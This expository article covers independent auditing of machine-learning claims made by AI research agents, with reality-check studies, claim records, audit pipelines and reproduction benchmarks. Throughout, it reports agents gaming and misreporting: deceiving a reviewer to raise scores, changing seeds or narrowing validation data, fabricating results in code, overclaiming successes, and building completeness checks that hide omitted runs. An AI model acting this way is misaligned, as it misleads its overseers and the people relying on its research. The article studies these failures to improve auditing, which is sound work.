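# Automated reality checks for machine-learning claims made by AI agents

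## What reality-check studies do, and why agents' results need them

A reality-check study takes published machine-learning methods that their inventors tested separately, each in its own way, and retests them all under the same conditions to see whether the reported gains hold. Quite often the newest method performs about as well as the oldest.

Until recently, people both made the claims and checked them. AI agents, which write code, run experiments and act on the results with little supervision, now make the same kinds of claims much faster. In an automated reality check, a machine auditor separate from the agent that made the claim would rerun the comparison on fair terms and report how much of the gain remains.

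### How a comparison works, and how it misleads

A machine-learning method produces a model from examples. To measure how good the model is, a researcher divides the examples into three parts. The model learns from the training data, and the researcher uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model. The researcher uses the test data only at the end, to compute the score reported in the paper on a metric such as accuracy, the share of right answers. If anyone uses the test data to make choices before then, a high score may just mean that those choices happened to suit those particular examples.

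A new method's score means little without the score of a baseline, the method it has to beat. Both methods have settings that training does not fix, such as how much each mistake changes the model, and researchers tune these settings by trying different values. A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations researchers may try, or the amount of compute they may use, to find the best one.

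Now suppose that the new method ran under conditions 1 (a certain network, data preparation and tuning budget) and the baseline under conditions 2. The difference between their scores has two parts:

reported gain = (new under 1 − baseline under 1) + (baseline under 1 − baseline under 2)

Only the first bracket is the gain from the method. The second is what the baseline would have gained from the better conditions, and a researcher who never runs the baseline under conditions 1 cannot separate the two. Even the first bracket can be due to chance, because training starts from random numbers and the same code gives a slightly different score each time. An illusory gain is a reported improvement that does not come from the credited method or does not exist outside the reported test.

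### The metric-learning case

Metric learning, a technique behind image search, trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind lie close together. Training minimises a loss function, a formula that penalises wrong distances. Two older loss functions are the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs beyond a set distance, and the triplet loss, which only requires an image to be closer to a match than to a non-match by some margin. Researchers later proposed many replacements, and often reported more than double the accuracy of the older losses.

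Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined those papers and their code and found that the conditions were not equal. Some papers used a network named GoogleNet and others the newer ResNet50. Even before any metric learning, GoogleNet finds a nearest neighbour of the right species 41.1% of the time on a standard set of bird photographs, and ResNet50 does so 48.7% of the time. Embedding sizes also varied, and larger ones score higher. Several papers described a plain way of cropping the training images while their code used a more effective one. The code for one 2019 paper included a trick that added 2 points on the bird data but that the paper never mentioned.

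The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints the results table of a 2017 paper and adds a column showing which network each method used. The paper's new method, margin loss, scores 72.7, compared with 69.5 for the next-best method, and it is the only method in the table that used ResNet50.

The scoring was also flawed. Most papers had no validation set, and their authors checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one. On a dataset with about 20,000 classes, untrained networks with random weights scored about 80 out of 100 by one popular metric, normalised mutual information.

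Many papers copied their baseline scores for the contrastive and triplet losses from earlier papers, and some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the available information. It drew N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, so a batch of 32 gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1.

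Musgrave and colleagues then ran 13 losses under a common protocol, including a second version of one loss that added a scheme for selecting training pairs. Every method had the same data splits, metrics, tuning effort and training conditions, including the pretrained network, embedding size, batch size and cropping. Each loss got 50 rounds of automated tuning. Every round trained four models on different parts of the training classes, so the test classes played no role in choosing the settings. Tuning therefore took 200 training runs per loss on each dataset. They repeated the final training ten times and reported averages with confidence intervals.

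Papers had shown relative improvements above 100% over the contrastive loss and close to 50% over the triplet loss. Under the common protocol, the trend from 2006 to 2019 was roughly flat. Each score below is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Dataset | Pretrained network, no metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
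| Birds (CUB200) | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 (MultiSimilarity with pair selection, 2019) |
| Cars (Cars196) | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 (CosFace, 2018) |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 (ArcFace, 2019) |

Some of the progress was real. On cars and products, the best newer loss is 3 to 4 points ahead of the 2006 loss, well outside the confidence intervals. But the 2006 loss already achieves about nine tenths of the best result's improvement over the untouched network, and it scores highest on birds. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the field lost more than four years of effort, and they list eight similar re-evaluations in other areas.

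### Three steps, and the judgment in each

An automated auditor can adopt three steps from this kind of study: rerunning the baselines under a common protocol, adding trivial and simple baselines, and testing on a wider range of datasets. Musgrave and colleagues completed the first step but only part of the other two, and at every step they made decisions that no protocol specified.

For the rerun they had to decide which methods to compare, what to hold fixed and what to tune, and what counted as part of a method. They included CosFace and ArcFace, face-recognition losses that metric-learning papers had consistently ignored, and these came out at or near the top. The seemingly neutral choice to fix the batch size at 32 held back one loss, FastAP, which caught up with the rest on the bird data when the batch size was raised to 256. The margin loss, the apparent winner of 2017, scored lowest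 on the products data, but a defender of the 2017 paper could fairly object that this was not their method, because it ran there without the sampling scheme its inventors had paired with it.

The second step is about scale. A trivial predictor is a rule that requires no model fitting, such as always answering with the most common class. A simple baseline is a standard model that takes little compute and is built with reasonable care. In the metric-learning study, the random networks and the untouched pretrained network served roughly as trivial predictors, and the 2006 losses served roughly as simple baselines. Deciding what counted as reasonable care took judgment, since the comparison tables had always included the contrastive loss, but in a version that nobody had taken the care to build well.

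The authors used only the three datasets that the field already used, so that readers could compare the new numbers with the old. Even among these three, a different loss performed best on each. Testing more widely requires datasets on which the method should work if the claim is true, and someone has to decide which datasets those are.

### Why authors' own comparisons say so little

Work on SMOTE provides evidence against trusting the comparisons that researchers publish with their methods. SMOTE, a 2002 technique for data in which one class is rare, makes artificial examples of that class by placing new points on the line between two existing ones. Researchers have published variants ever since. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audits a hand-picked set of mostly influential papers on rare-class data. In 69 of the studies, researchers proposed their own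 method, and in 68 of those they declared it the overall winner, 27 times without reservation and 41 times with some exception.

These claims of victory cannot all be right. Whenever a former winner reappears in a later study, it ranks below that study's own proposal. A reported win helps a reader only if good methods produce it more often than poor ones, and with 68 wins out of 69, the two rates can hardly differ. The review describes an independent benchmark by Kovács (2019) that compared 85 such techniques on 104 datasets. For each type of model, the best technique beat plain SMOTE by between 0.003 and 0.009 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

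This pattern can arise without cheating. Researchers adjust their own method until it outperforms the alternatives, and methods that never do are seldom published. Intharah and colleagues found that in 35 of 71 studies, the authors had chosen the reported settings by looking at results on the evaluation data, a practice that has become more common since 2010. One study compared the best of 294 configurations of its new method with the best of 2 configurations of SMOTE. Significance tests do not correct for this because researchers run them on the same data they used to choose the settings.

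Simple comparisons have become rarer. The share of studies that included a run without resampling fell from 86% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. Such comparisons matter in this field because, on the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the common class gave 97.68%.

The only study that found no advantage for its own method was the only one with a protocol registered in advance. One case proves little, and the audit covers only tabular data, but the result fits the suspicion that much of the advantage reported in other studies comes from the freedom to keep adjusting the protocol.

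### Claims from agents

An agent-produced claim is a statement by an AI system, based on experiments it ran itself, that one method beats another by some amount. These claims usually come from a loop in which the agent proposes a change, runs it, reads the score, and keeps the change if the score improved. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe a well-known minimal version by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In this version, the agent edits a single training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, reads a validation score, and commits or reverts the edit. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses the same rule, called "commit-or-discard", in which a change that beats the current champion becomes the new baseline.

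The first difference from human research is the number of experiments. At five minutes a run, one graphics processor can complete 96 experiments in eight hours. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents three training tasks. The agents submitted 1,197 trials and kept 45. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed or broke a limit. On one task, ten agents working in parallel finished about 18 trials an hour. No group of three researchers can check every such result as closely as metric learning was checked.

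Agents can also retry with little effort, and choosing the best score from many retries can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose that none of the agent's edits changes the true score, and that each measurement carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 measurements will be about 1.5σ above the true score, the best of 100 about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ. Something similar happened in *Build, Don't Play* (2026), where agents developed a program to play a video game. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to select it but lost 0.7 on unseen seeds.

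The loop also favors the new method, which gets every trial, while the baseline is usually the agent's starting code, unchanged. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the starting score came from a single run and the agents then had 200 trials. That is reasonable for improving a public recipe, which was the aim. But if an agent then reports that its new method beats the old one, the comparison is uneven in the same way as 294 configurations against 2.

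Good design removes some of this. In *FML-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, the agent sees only validation scores for 100 steps. The surrounding software then runs the best version once on held-out data, which the agent could not see or score against while it worked. Without this separation, agents can go wrong in cruder ways. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions agents that raise the score by changing the random seed or narrowing the validation data.

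The last difference, which favours the auditor, is that an agent can leave a complete research record, with its code, logs, outputs and history of attempts. A human paper rarely lists failed attempts, so a reader cannot know whether the result is the best of 2 or of 294. Ning and colleagues stored the hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the score, the status and any crash reason for every trial. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological flaws in agents' research. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

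### Kinds of illusory gain

The faults in these studies recur often enough to list, each with the check most likely to expose it. Several can occur together, and the metric-learning papers collectively had at least four.

| Kind of illusory gain | How it arises | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported result | The number or the method in the claim differs from what the agent ran | Compare the claim with the research record |
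| Lucky run | The agent reports the best of many noisy scores | Repeat with new random seeds |
| Unequal conditions | The new method gets a better network, more data or more compute | Rerun both under a common protocol |
| Weak baseline | The baseline gets poor code, little tuning or a copied score | Rebuild it and give it an equal tuning budget |
| Flattering metric | A useless model also scores well | Add a trivial predictor |
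| Needless complexity | A cheap standard model does as well | Add a simple baseline |
| Choice on test data | Test scores guide the settings or the selection | Score once on held-out data |
| Leakage | Test examples or their answers reach the training | Inspect the code and test on fresh data |
| Narrow gain | The method wins only on the datasets in the claim | Test on more datasets |

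## Writing down the claim and checking the research record

An audit begins with reading, which takes few resources compared with training a model. The auditor turns the agent's report into a claim record, decides what result would count as a pass, and traces every number to the code and output that produced it. The auditor can find many faults this way before anyone runs an experiment. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested this kind of reading on 1,149 recent machine-learning papers with public code. For about 90% of the papers, the best agent identified at least one problem that human users had also reported, without running any code, though it was weaker at locating problems exactly.

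### The claim record

In an invented example, an agent reports that a new training loss raises accuracy from 71.0% to 73.5% on a dataset with two classes of equal size. The agent compared the loss with one baseline, which it did not tune, and only on this dataset. It concludes that the new loss is better in general.

That report leaves much unspecified. The gain can be described as 2.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 3.5%, or 8.6% fewer errors, but these descriptions are no longer equivalent if a rerun changes the baseline's score. The claim record specifies such details in seven fields.

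| Field | Entry for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Method | The new training loss, in the exact code version and settings behind the 73.5% |
| Baseline | The same network with its standard loss at default settings, untuned |
| Dataset | One balanced two-class dataset, with the agent's own split into training, validation and test data |
| Metric | Accuracy on the test data, in percent |
| Size of gain | 2.5 points, from 71.0% to 73.5% |
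| Scope | Narrow claim: better on this dataset. Broad claim: better in general |
| Pass rule | Narrow claim: with equal tuning budgets and ten new runs of each method, the average gain on held-out data is at least 1.25 points and its 95% confidence interval lies above zero. Broad claim: the narrow claim passes, and the average gain is also positive over further datasets that the auditor lists before the first run |

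The scope field splits the claim in two because the agent has evidence for only one half. Without the split, a successful rerun on the original dataset could look like support for the general conclusion.

The pass rule's threshold of 1.25 points, half the claimed gain, is a judgment call. Requiring the full 2.5 would be too strict, because a true gain of exactly 2.5 would still produce a measured average below that about half the time by chance. But if any gain above zero were enough, a reliable gain of 0.2 points would pass, even though the agent claimed much more. Someone with more at stake might choose a higher threshold.

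The auditor has to set the bar, whatever it is, before the first run. Without a rule, an auditor whose rerun gave 1.1 points could find good reasons to call that either a confirmation or a failure. Whoever submitted the claim should also confirm the record by then. Otherwise they can object later that the auditor tested something else, as a defender of the 2017 margin loss could.

### The ARIS audit

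After writing down the claim, the auditor checks the research files. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system in which one AI model does machine-learning research and a second reviews it. By default, the two come from different model families, such as Claude for the researcher and GPT for the reviewer, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Yang, Li and Li added a three-stage audit after users' reports and their own debugging showed that the research agent could produce misleading results. They write that the agent will try various ways of deceiving the reviewer to raise its score quickly.

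In the first stage, the reviewer reads the evaluation code and output files and looks for five faults:

- The "correct" answers come from a model instead of the dataset.
- The code divides a score by something computed from the model's own predictions, which can inflate it.
- A claimed number matches no output file.
- The report describes metrics or branches of code that never ran.
- The conclusion goes beyond the datasets, seeds or settings that the agent tested.

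The invented claim has the last fault on its face, with one dataset and a conclusion about losses in general.

The second stage matches results to claims. Each claim is recorded in a ledger with the evidence for and against it and one of three verdicts: supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that failed the first stage cannot count as fully supported until someone resolves the problem. If the output files contain 71.0% and 73.5%, the agent's account of what it measured is supported, but the broad conclusion is partially supported at best.

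In the third stage, ARIS opens a new reviewer session with no memory of the earlier conversation. This reviewer compares every number in the finished paper with the ledger, the raw results and the configuration files. It looks for numbers that differ, a best seed presented as a typical one, settings that changed between experiment and paper, and faulty arithmetic. It gives each number a label such as exact match, acceptable rounding, number mismatch, configuration mismatch or missing evidence. A reported accuracy of 73.5% would pass as acceptable rounding of a logged 0.7349, but it should not pass if it was the best of five seeds and the paper presented it as typical.

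One rule in ARIS is worth copying in any audit. The research agent gives the reviewer file paths and an objective but no summary of the work, because a reviewer who starts from a summary will assess the summary instead. Other parts suit an in-house assistant better than an independent auditor, since the second stage runs without the outside reviewer and a failed audit does not stop the research. Yang and colleagues call the whole procedure advisory and have not tested it in a controlled comparison. They document one overnight run on one paper, in which the system dropped unsupported claims and the score from the AI reviewer it was trying to satisfy rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10.

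### What audits have found

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measures how often AI-written papers fail checks like these. It defines a fabrication as a mismatch between the method a paper describes and the one its code implements, or between the reported results and those the code produces. The definition doesn't require intent, so an ordinary coding bug can count.

The auditor, a coding agent, first lists every numerical result and figure label in a paper as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any stored logs, which settles some claims, and runs experiments to check the rest. It labels each claim as verified, as one of three kinds of fabrication (in the data, the experiment or the result), or as one of two kinds of unverifiable (no code, or too little evidence). The 144 papers came from three automated research systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) and from Agents4Science,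 a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
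| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Across all 6,978 claims, the rate was 21.2%. Most fabrications were experiments whose code did not do what the paper described, and in 45% of those, fixed or simulated values replaced part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal, but its script calculated this figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

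The auditor found that 11.7% of claims in the accepted conference papers were fabricated, against 53.6% in the rejected ones, but the gap is largely due to the two thirds of claims in accepted papers that it could not check. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. A missing record lowers the measured rate of fabrication, so an audit that counts only proven faults rewards agents for leaving records out.

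Six researchers checked the fabrications flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Precision doesn't account for missed fabrications. With a different coding agent, the same procedure flagged 337 fabrications in the same papers and the researchers confirmed 270, so the more precise version probably missed close to half of the fabrications, if not more. Measuring misses properly requires planting errors in reports, as *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does by altering values, sample sizes and caveats.

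Papers by human researchers do not set a high standard either. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes running a system called AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent compared each paper with its code, and a second pass tried to refute the findings. Code was available for 87 papers, and AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in them, 388 of medium or high severity. For only 8% of papers, it located the code behind every result it traced. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial.

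The second pass matters because auditing models also make mistakes. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission, the auditor rated the code's calls to the OpenAI models "gpt-5" and "o3" a critical fault, on the grounds that neither model existed as of January 2025. Both came out later that year. A sounder criticism in the same report was that the submission contained no experimental outputs.

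More recent agents still fail often. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on follow-up studies that ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, had proposed to their own papers. Each agent attempted 15 of these studies and submitted a paper, code and logs. An AI judge graded every submission four times against a list of integrity conditions that the agents had seen in advance. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one condition. In 90, the paper and the code disagreed; in 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not done.

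The grading was all-or-nothing, so a submission could fail for a small fault, such as claiming ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Results also varied widely, with GPT-6-Astra passing on 11 of its 15 papers and six of the nine agents never passing. GPT-6-Astra was itself the judge, so the grading may have been biased toward OpenAI's agents. Other researchers regraded 30 submissions with a Claude model, which passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. OpenAI's agents still did best, so the ranking of the companies seems more reliable than the failure rate.

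Lee and colleagues also read the working logs of 64 submissions, and in 58 they found the agent too lenient in checking its own work. One agent planned a set of experiments but left four out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that script's list, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. An auditor that reuses the agent's checks will have the same gaps, so it should build its checklist from the claim record.

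### Real numbers in the wrong place

Searching the agent's files for a number is a poor way to check it, because most of the unsupported numbers in these papers are real results attached to the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), who did the regrading, also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were actual results and 53 lacked support. Only 6 of the 53 appeared nowhere in the files. The other 47 belonged to a different experiment, metric or run: a baseline's score credited to the new method, a standard deviation given as an error, or one seed's result given as the average. A plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

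The authors built a checker that uses fixed rules and no AI model to test where a number comes from. It would check the 73.5% in the invented claim as follows.

1. It collects the words around the number in the report, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to 73.5%, which means anything from 0.7345 to 0.7355. It ignores bulk data, and it never counts the agent's own prose or code as evidence.
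3. It scores each match by how many words the claim shares with the file path and label of the stored value:

   score = shared words / √(words in the claim or the label × words in the claim)

4. It repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one, from 72.5% to 74.5%. If any of them scores as well as 73.5%, the match could be a coincidence.

The checker certifies a number if it scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten false values. In one submission, 0.8749 matched a stored entry labelled as half-chain entropy, the quantity the sentence described, and scored 0.38. In another, 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker rightly did not certify it.

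The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correct. But it certified about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of those it left uncertified were fine (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not show that the agent was wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised almost all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. When the two methods agreed, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

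This makes the rule-based checker most useful for long papers with hundreds of numbers. The invented claim depends on only two numbers, so the auditor can trace each from the sentence in the report to the log entry, the run that wrote it, and that run's code and settings.

### What the agent has to hand over

None of this is possible without the files. Luo and colleagues' model also needed them to spot flawed research. The auditor should demand four things.

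| Item | What the auditor does with it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code, including the evaluation script and settings | Checks that the method and metric match the claim record | Ask for it; without it, mark the claim unverifiable |
| Logs and raw outputs for every seed | Traces each reported number to a run | Treat the number as unsupported until a rerun produces it |
| All attempts, including failures, with times | Counts the tries behind the best result | Assume that the agent picked the best of many, and rely only on new runs and held-out data |
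| Environment: software versions, hardware, data version, seeds | Rebuilds the conditions of the run | Rebuild them as closely as possible, and do not blame the agent alone if the result differs |

Agents rarely report the third item unless asked. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) lists four faults in two automated research systems, including choosing results after seeing them. This fault can't be detected from a log that contains only the selected run.

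Having the surrounding software save every run automatically, as Ning and colleagues did, is safer than relying on the agent to keep a complete record. Lee and colleagues' instructions called for a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work, but 128 of the 135 submissions still had inadequate files or records.

When something is missing, the auditor should first ask for it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a workable routine. Agents checked 133 figures and tables, the organisers raised the open problems with ten papers' authors, and a second audit followed. The authors then addressed the remaining problems with further clarifications or revisions. An AI agent can usually respond faster than a human author if its files still exist.

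If the gap remains, the auditor should mark the claim "unverifiable" rather than "false" or "passed". Many untraced numbers turn out to be sound, so calling the claim false would be unfair, but passing it would reward poor records. The auditor can still test the claim if the report describes the method well enough to rebuild it, though a success would support the rebuilt method and provide little evidence about what the agent originally did.

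### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the invented claim passes every check so far. The code implements the new loss as described, the logs contain both 71.0% and 73.5%, the agent made no hidden attempts, and it has withdrawn the words "in general". But the baseline is still untuned, so the 2.5-point gain could disappear once someone tunes it, even though the record is accurate. The same problem affected the weak baseline scores that metric-learning papers copied from one another.

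## Repeating the claimed result

Once the record is in order, the auditor runs the experiment again and compares the new result with the agent's. This has to come before any work on the baseline, because the later tests all need a working copy of the method. Repeating a result can be difficult. In one recent benchmark, the best AI agent recovered the published number for only 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models.

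### What to rerun, and how close it must come

Researchers usually headline their largest model, but a smaller one often supports the same claim with much less compute. For the *RECLAIM* benchmark, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and picked from each the reported configuration that established the central claim with the least compute. Before any agent started, they wrote down the metric, the reported value, the data it covered and the result that would count as a success. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on satellite photographs, which takes about four minutes to reproduce on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

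It matters that the authors reported the configuration, because a smaller one chosen by the auditor would have no published number to compare with, and the method may not work at that size. Rerunning an agent's claim often takes little compute anyway, since many come from training runs of a few minutes. The invented claim has only one configuration, so the auditor reruns that.

The auditor also needs a tolerance for chance differences between runs. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the average of n reported runs and the average of m new ones should differ by no more than this about 95% of the time:

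tolerance = 1.96 × σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose σ is 0.3 points for the invented claim, and the agent and the auditor each run the new loss once. The tolerance is then about 0.8 points, so the rerun's result should be between 72.7% and 74.3%.

A fixed percentage of the score is a worse tolerance. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system, ABE-Ralph, with a two-part rule. The new method must come out on the same side of the baseline as in the paper, and its score must be close to the reported one, which in the sample contract means within 5%. For the invented claim, 5% of 73.5 is 3.7 points, which is more than the claimed gain. A rerun with 71.1% for the new loss and 71.0% for the baseline would pass both parts, although the gain would be almost gone. The tolerance has to be small compared with the gain, and if σ is too large for that, the auditor needs more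 runs.

### Running, retraining and rebuilding

How much the auditor must redo depends on what the original researcher provided. If the code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns) are all available, the auditor only has to run the evaluation. It has to train the model first if the weights are missing, and write code for the method from its description if the code is missing.

An auditor can rerun the saved files, retrain the model, or rebuild the experiment with new code. Rerunning the files shows that they produce the claimed number, but it also repeats any bug in them, such as a leak of test examples into the training data. Retraining with a different random seed can also expose a lucky run. A successful rebuild is the most convincing result, because someone writing new code is unlikely to make the same mistakes. But when a rebuild fails, the fault may well be in the new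 code.

The auditor first has to get the software working. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent a bare container, a sealed software environment that lacked even the standard deep-learning library. Several runs failed because packages did not exist for the cluster's type of processor. One agent handled this well by building a missing package from source. On another paper, the same agent used a substitute without checking it, and the grader disqualified the run.

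### Results from RECLAIM

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers by what their authors had released. Each agent received the paper, links to the released files and the target value, but had to work out the configuration itself. It could use up to 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on the paper. The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and each tried every paper once.

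| Tier | What the agent had to do | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run (34 papers) | Run released code on released data and weights | 41% (DeepSeek) | 23% |
| Retrain (33 papers) | Train the model with released code, then evaluate it | 27% (DeepSeek and Muse Spark) | 22% |
| Reimplement (33 papers) | Write the method from the paper | 15% (Muse Spark) | 10% |

None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026. The authors left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the rates are a poor guide to what the best agents can do. They also note that newer models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is known to work. Much of the difficulty in RECLAIM therefore probably comes from papers whose released files are incomplete, unclear or require particular hardware. People also fail to reproduce some papers.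 In a 2019 effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That is far above 15%, but the papers and the standard of success were different.

More compute would not have helped much. Failed attempts used 29% of their compute allowance on average, and all attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, the agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. An average attempt cost about $12, and each confirmed reproduction cost about $66.

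Most of the failures came from carelessness. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, sometimes because the authors' settings file disagreed with their paper. Another 31 attempts broke down before producing a number, 24 got stuck installing software, 13 never launched an experiment and 9 repeated a number that came with the authors' files. In the largest group, 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so the misses could be due to the agent, chance, the hardware or the paper.

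Successful agents ran the authors' main script more often than unsuccessful ones did (58 of 73 successes, against 160 of 299 failures). When they had to rebuild a component, they checked it against a number in the paper before spending compute on it. Any auditor can do the same with little effort.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every attempt from its logs and outputs and treated the agent's own report as unproven. This was necessary because the agents claimed 128 successes, while the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes but the grader found only 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the grader found 27. Three people also graded the attempts, one person per attempt, without seeing the model's verdicts. Their agreement with the model on which attempts had succeeded had an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that counts both missed and false successes and equals 1 when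 there are none. If the people also found 73 successes, about 60 of them would match the model's. The grader is therefore accurate enough for comparing agents, but too error-prone to settle a single disputed claim.

### Missing baselines and shrunken experiments

A rerun can finish without errors and still not test the claim. Yu and colleagues used ABE-Ralph to reproduce 30 well-known papers. The system gave the agent a written contract listing the datasets, baselines and essential parts of each method. Although 93% of the runs executed properly, 17 of the 30 had at least one fault that affected what the result meant or whether the system could read it.

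Sometimes the baseline was missing. DDIM is designed to generate images faster than an earlier method, DDPM, but the agent never ran DDPM, so it had no evidence about which was faster. For SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, the agent queued the comparison methods but never ran them, and showed only that SimCLR did better than chance.

Other runs used too little training data. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, needs training on a huge collection of images before it learns a specific task. The agent skipped that stage, lost 20 points of accuracy and found that older networks did better. It also trained PEGASUS, a text summariser, from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of loading the released weights, and PEGASUS scored well below the two models it was supposed to beat. An auditor that trusted these runs would have rejected both papers based on experiments that neither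 paper proposed.

The contract should therefore list what the auditor may not change, along with a few safe ways to save compute. If memory runs out, ABE-Ralph allows the agent to process a batch in smaller pieces but not to shrink the images. Checking the final number does little to catch forbidden changes. The average score of the reproductions fell by 0.7 points out of 100 when Yu and colleagues switched off the numerical check, and by 5.5 when they switched off a language model's review of whether the experiment still tested the claim. The numerical check may look weak partly because, in their published pseudocode, it compares no scores and only confirms that the results file has entries for the right datasets and method.

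Researchers can also train agents to scale experiments down while staying faithful to the original. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. The agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to produce that figure from its own experiment, using a seventh of a graphics processor for one hour. If the full experiment is too large for that budget, the agent is supposed to run the most faithful smaller version. A judge model scores the attempt on how closely the figure matches, how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements the described method, how well the agent used its compute, and whether the agent was honest.

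Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a much larger coding agent. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 73% of the time on the machine-learning tasks it had trained on, and 60% of the time on held-out tasks about AI in the sciences. The difference in conduct is clearest in a task where a network had to learn a timed signal and training at first failed. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5, working on its own, nudged the network towards the answer and then picked a saved version with flattering results.

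The scores need some caution because the judge that trained Faraday also graded it. The judge's rankings correlated at only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.30. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better. In a second study, experts looked at 41 cases where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, and they preferred it to both rivals in 29.

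Two of the five criteria reward a result that looks like the paper's and supports its claim, and the papers are all well known. A model trained on these criteria could learn to confirm whatever claim it is given. Training an auditor would require mixing in false claims and rewarding the agent for failing to reproduce them.

### When independent attempts disagree

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to run a scaled experiment for every claim where one was feasible, state its size relative to the original, and label anything much reduced as a toy. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants only $20 of computing credit each, enough for about ten H100-hours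 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues used.

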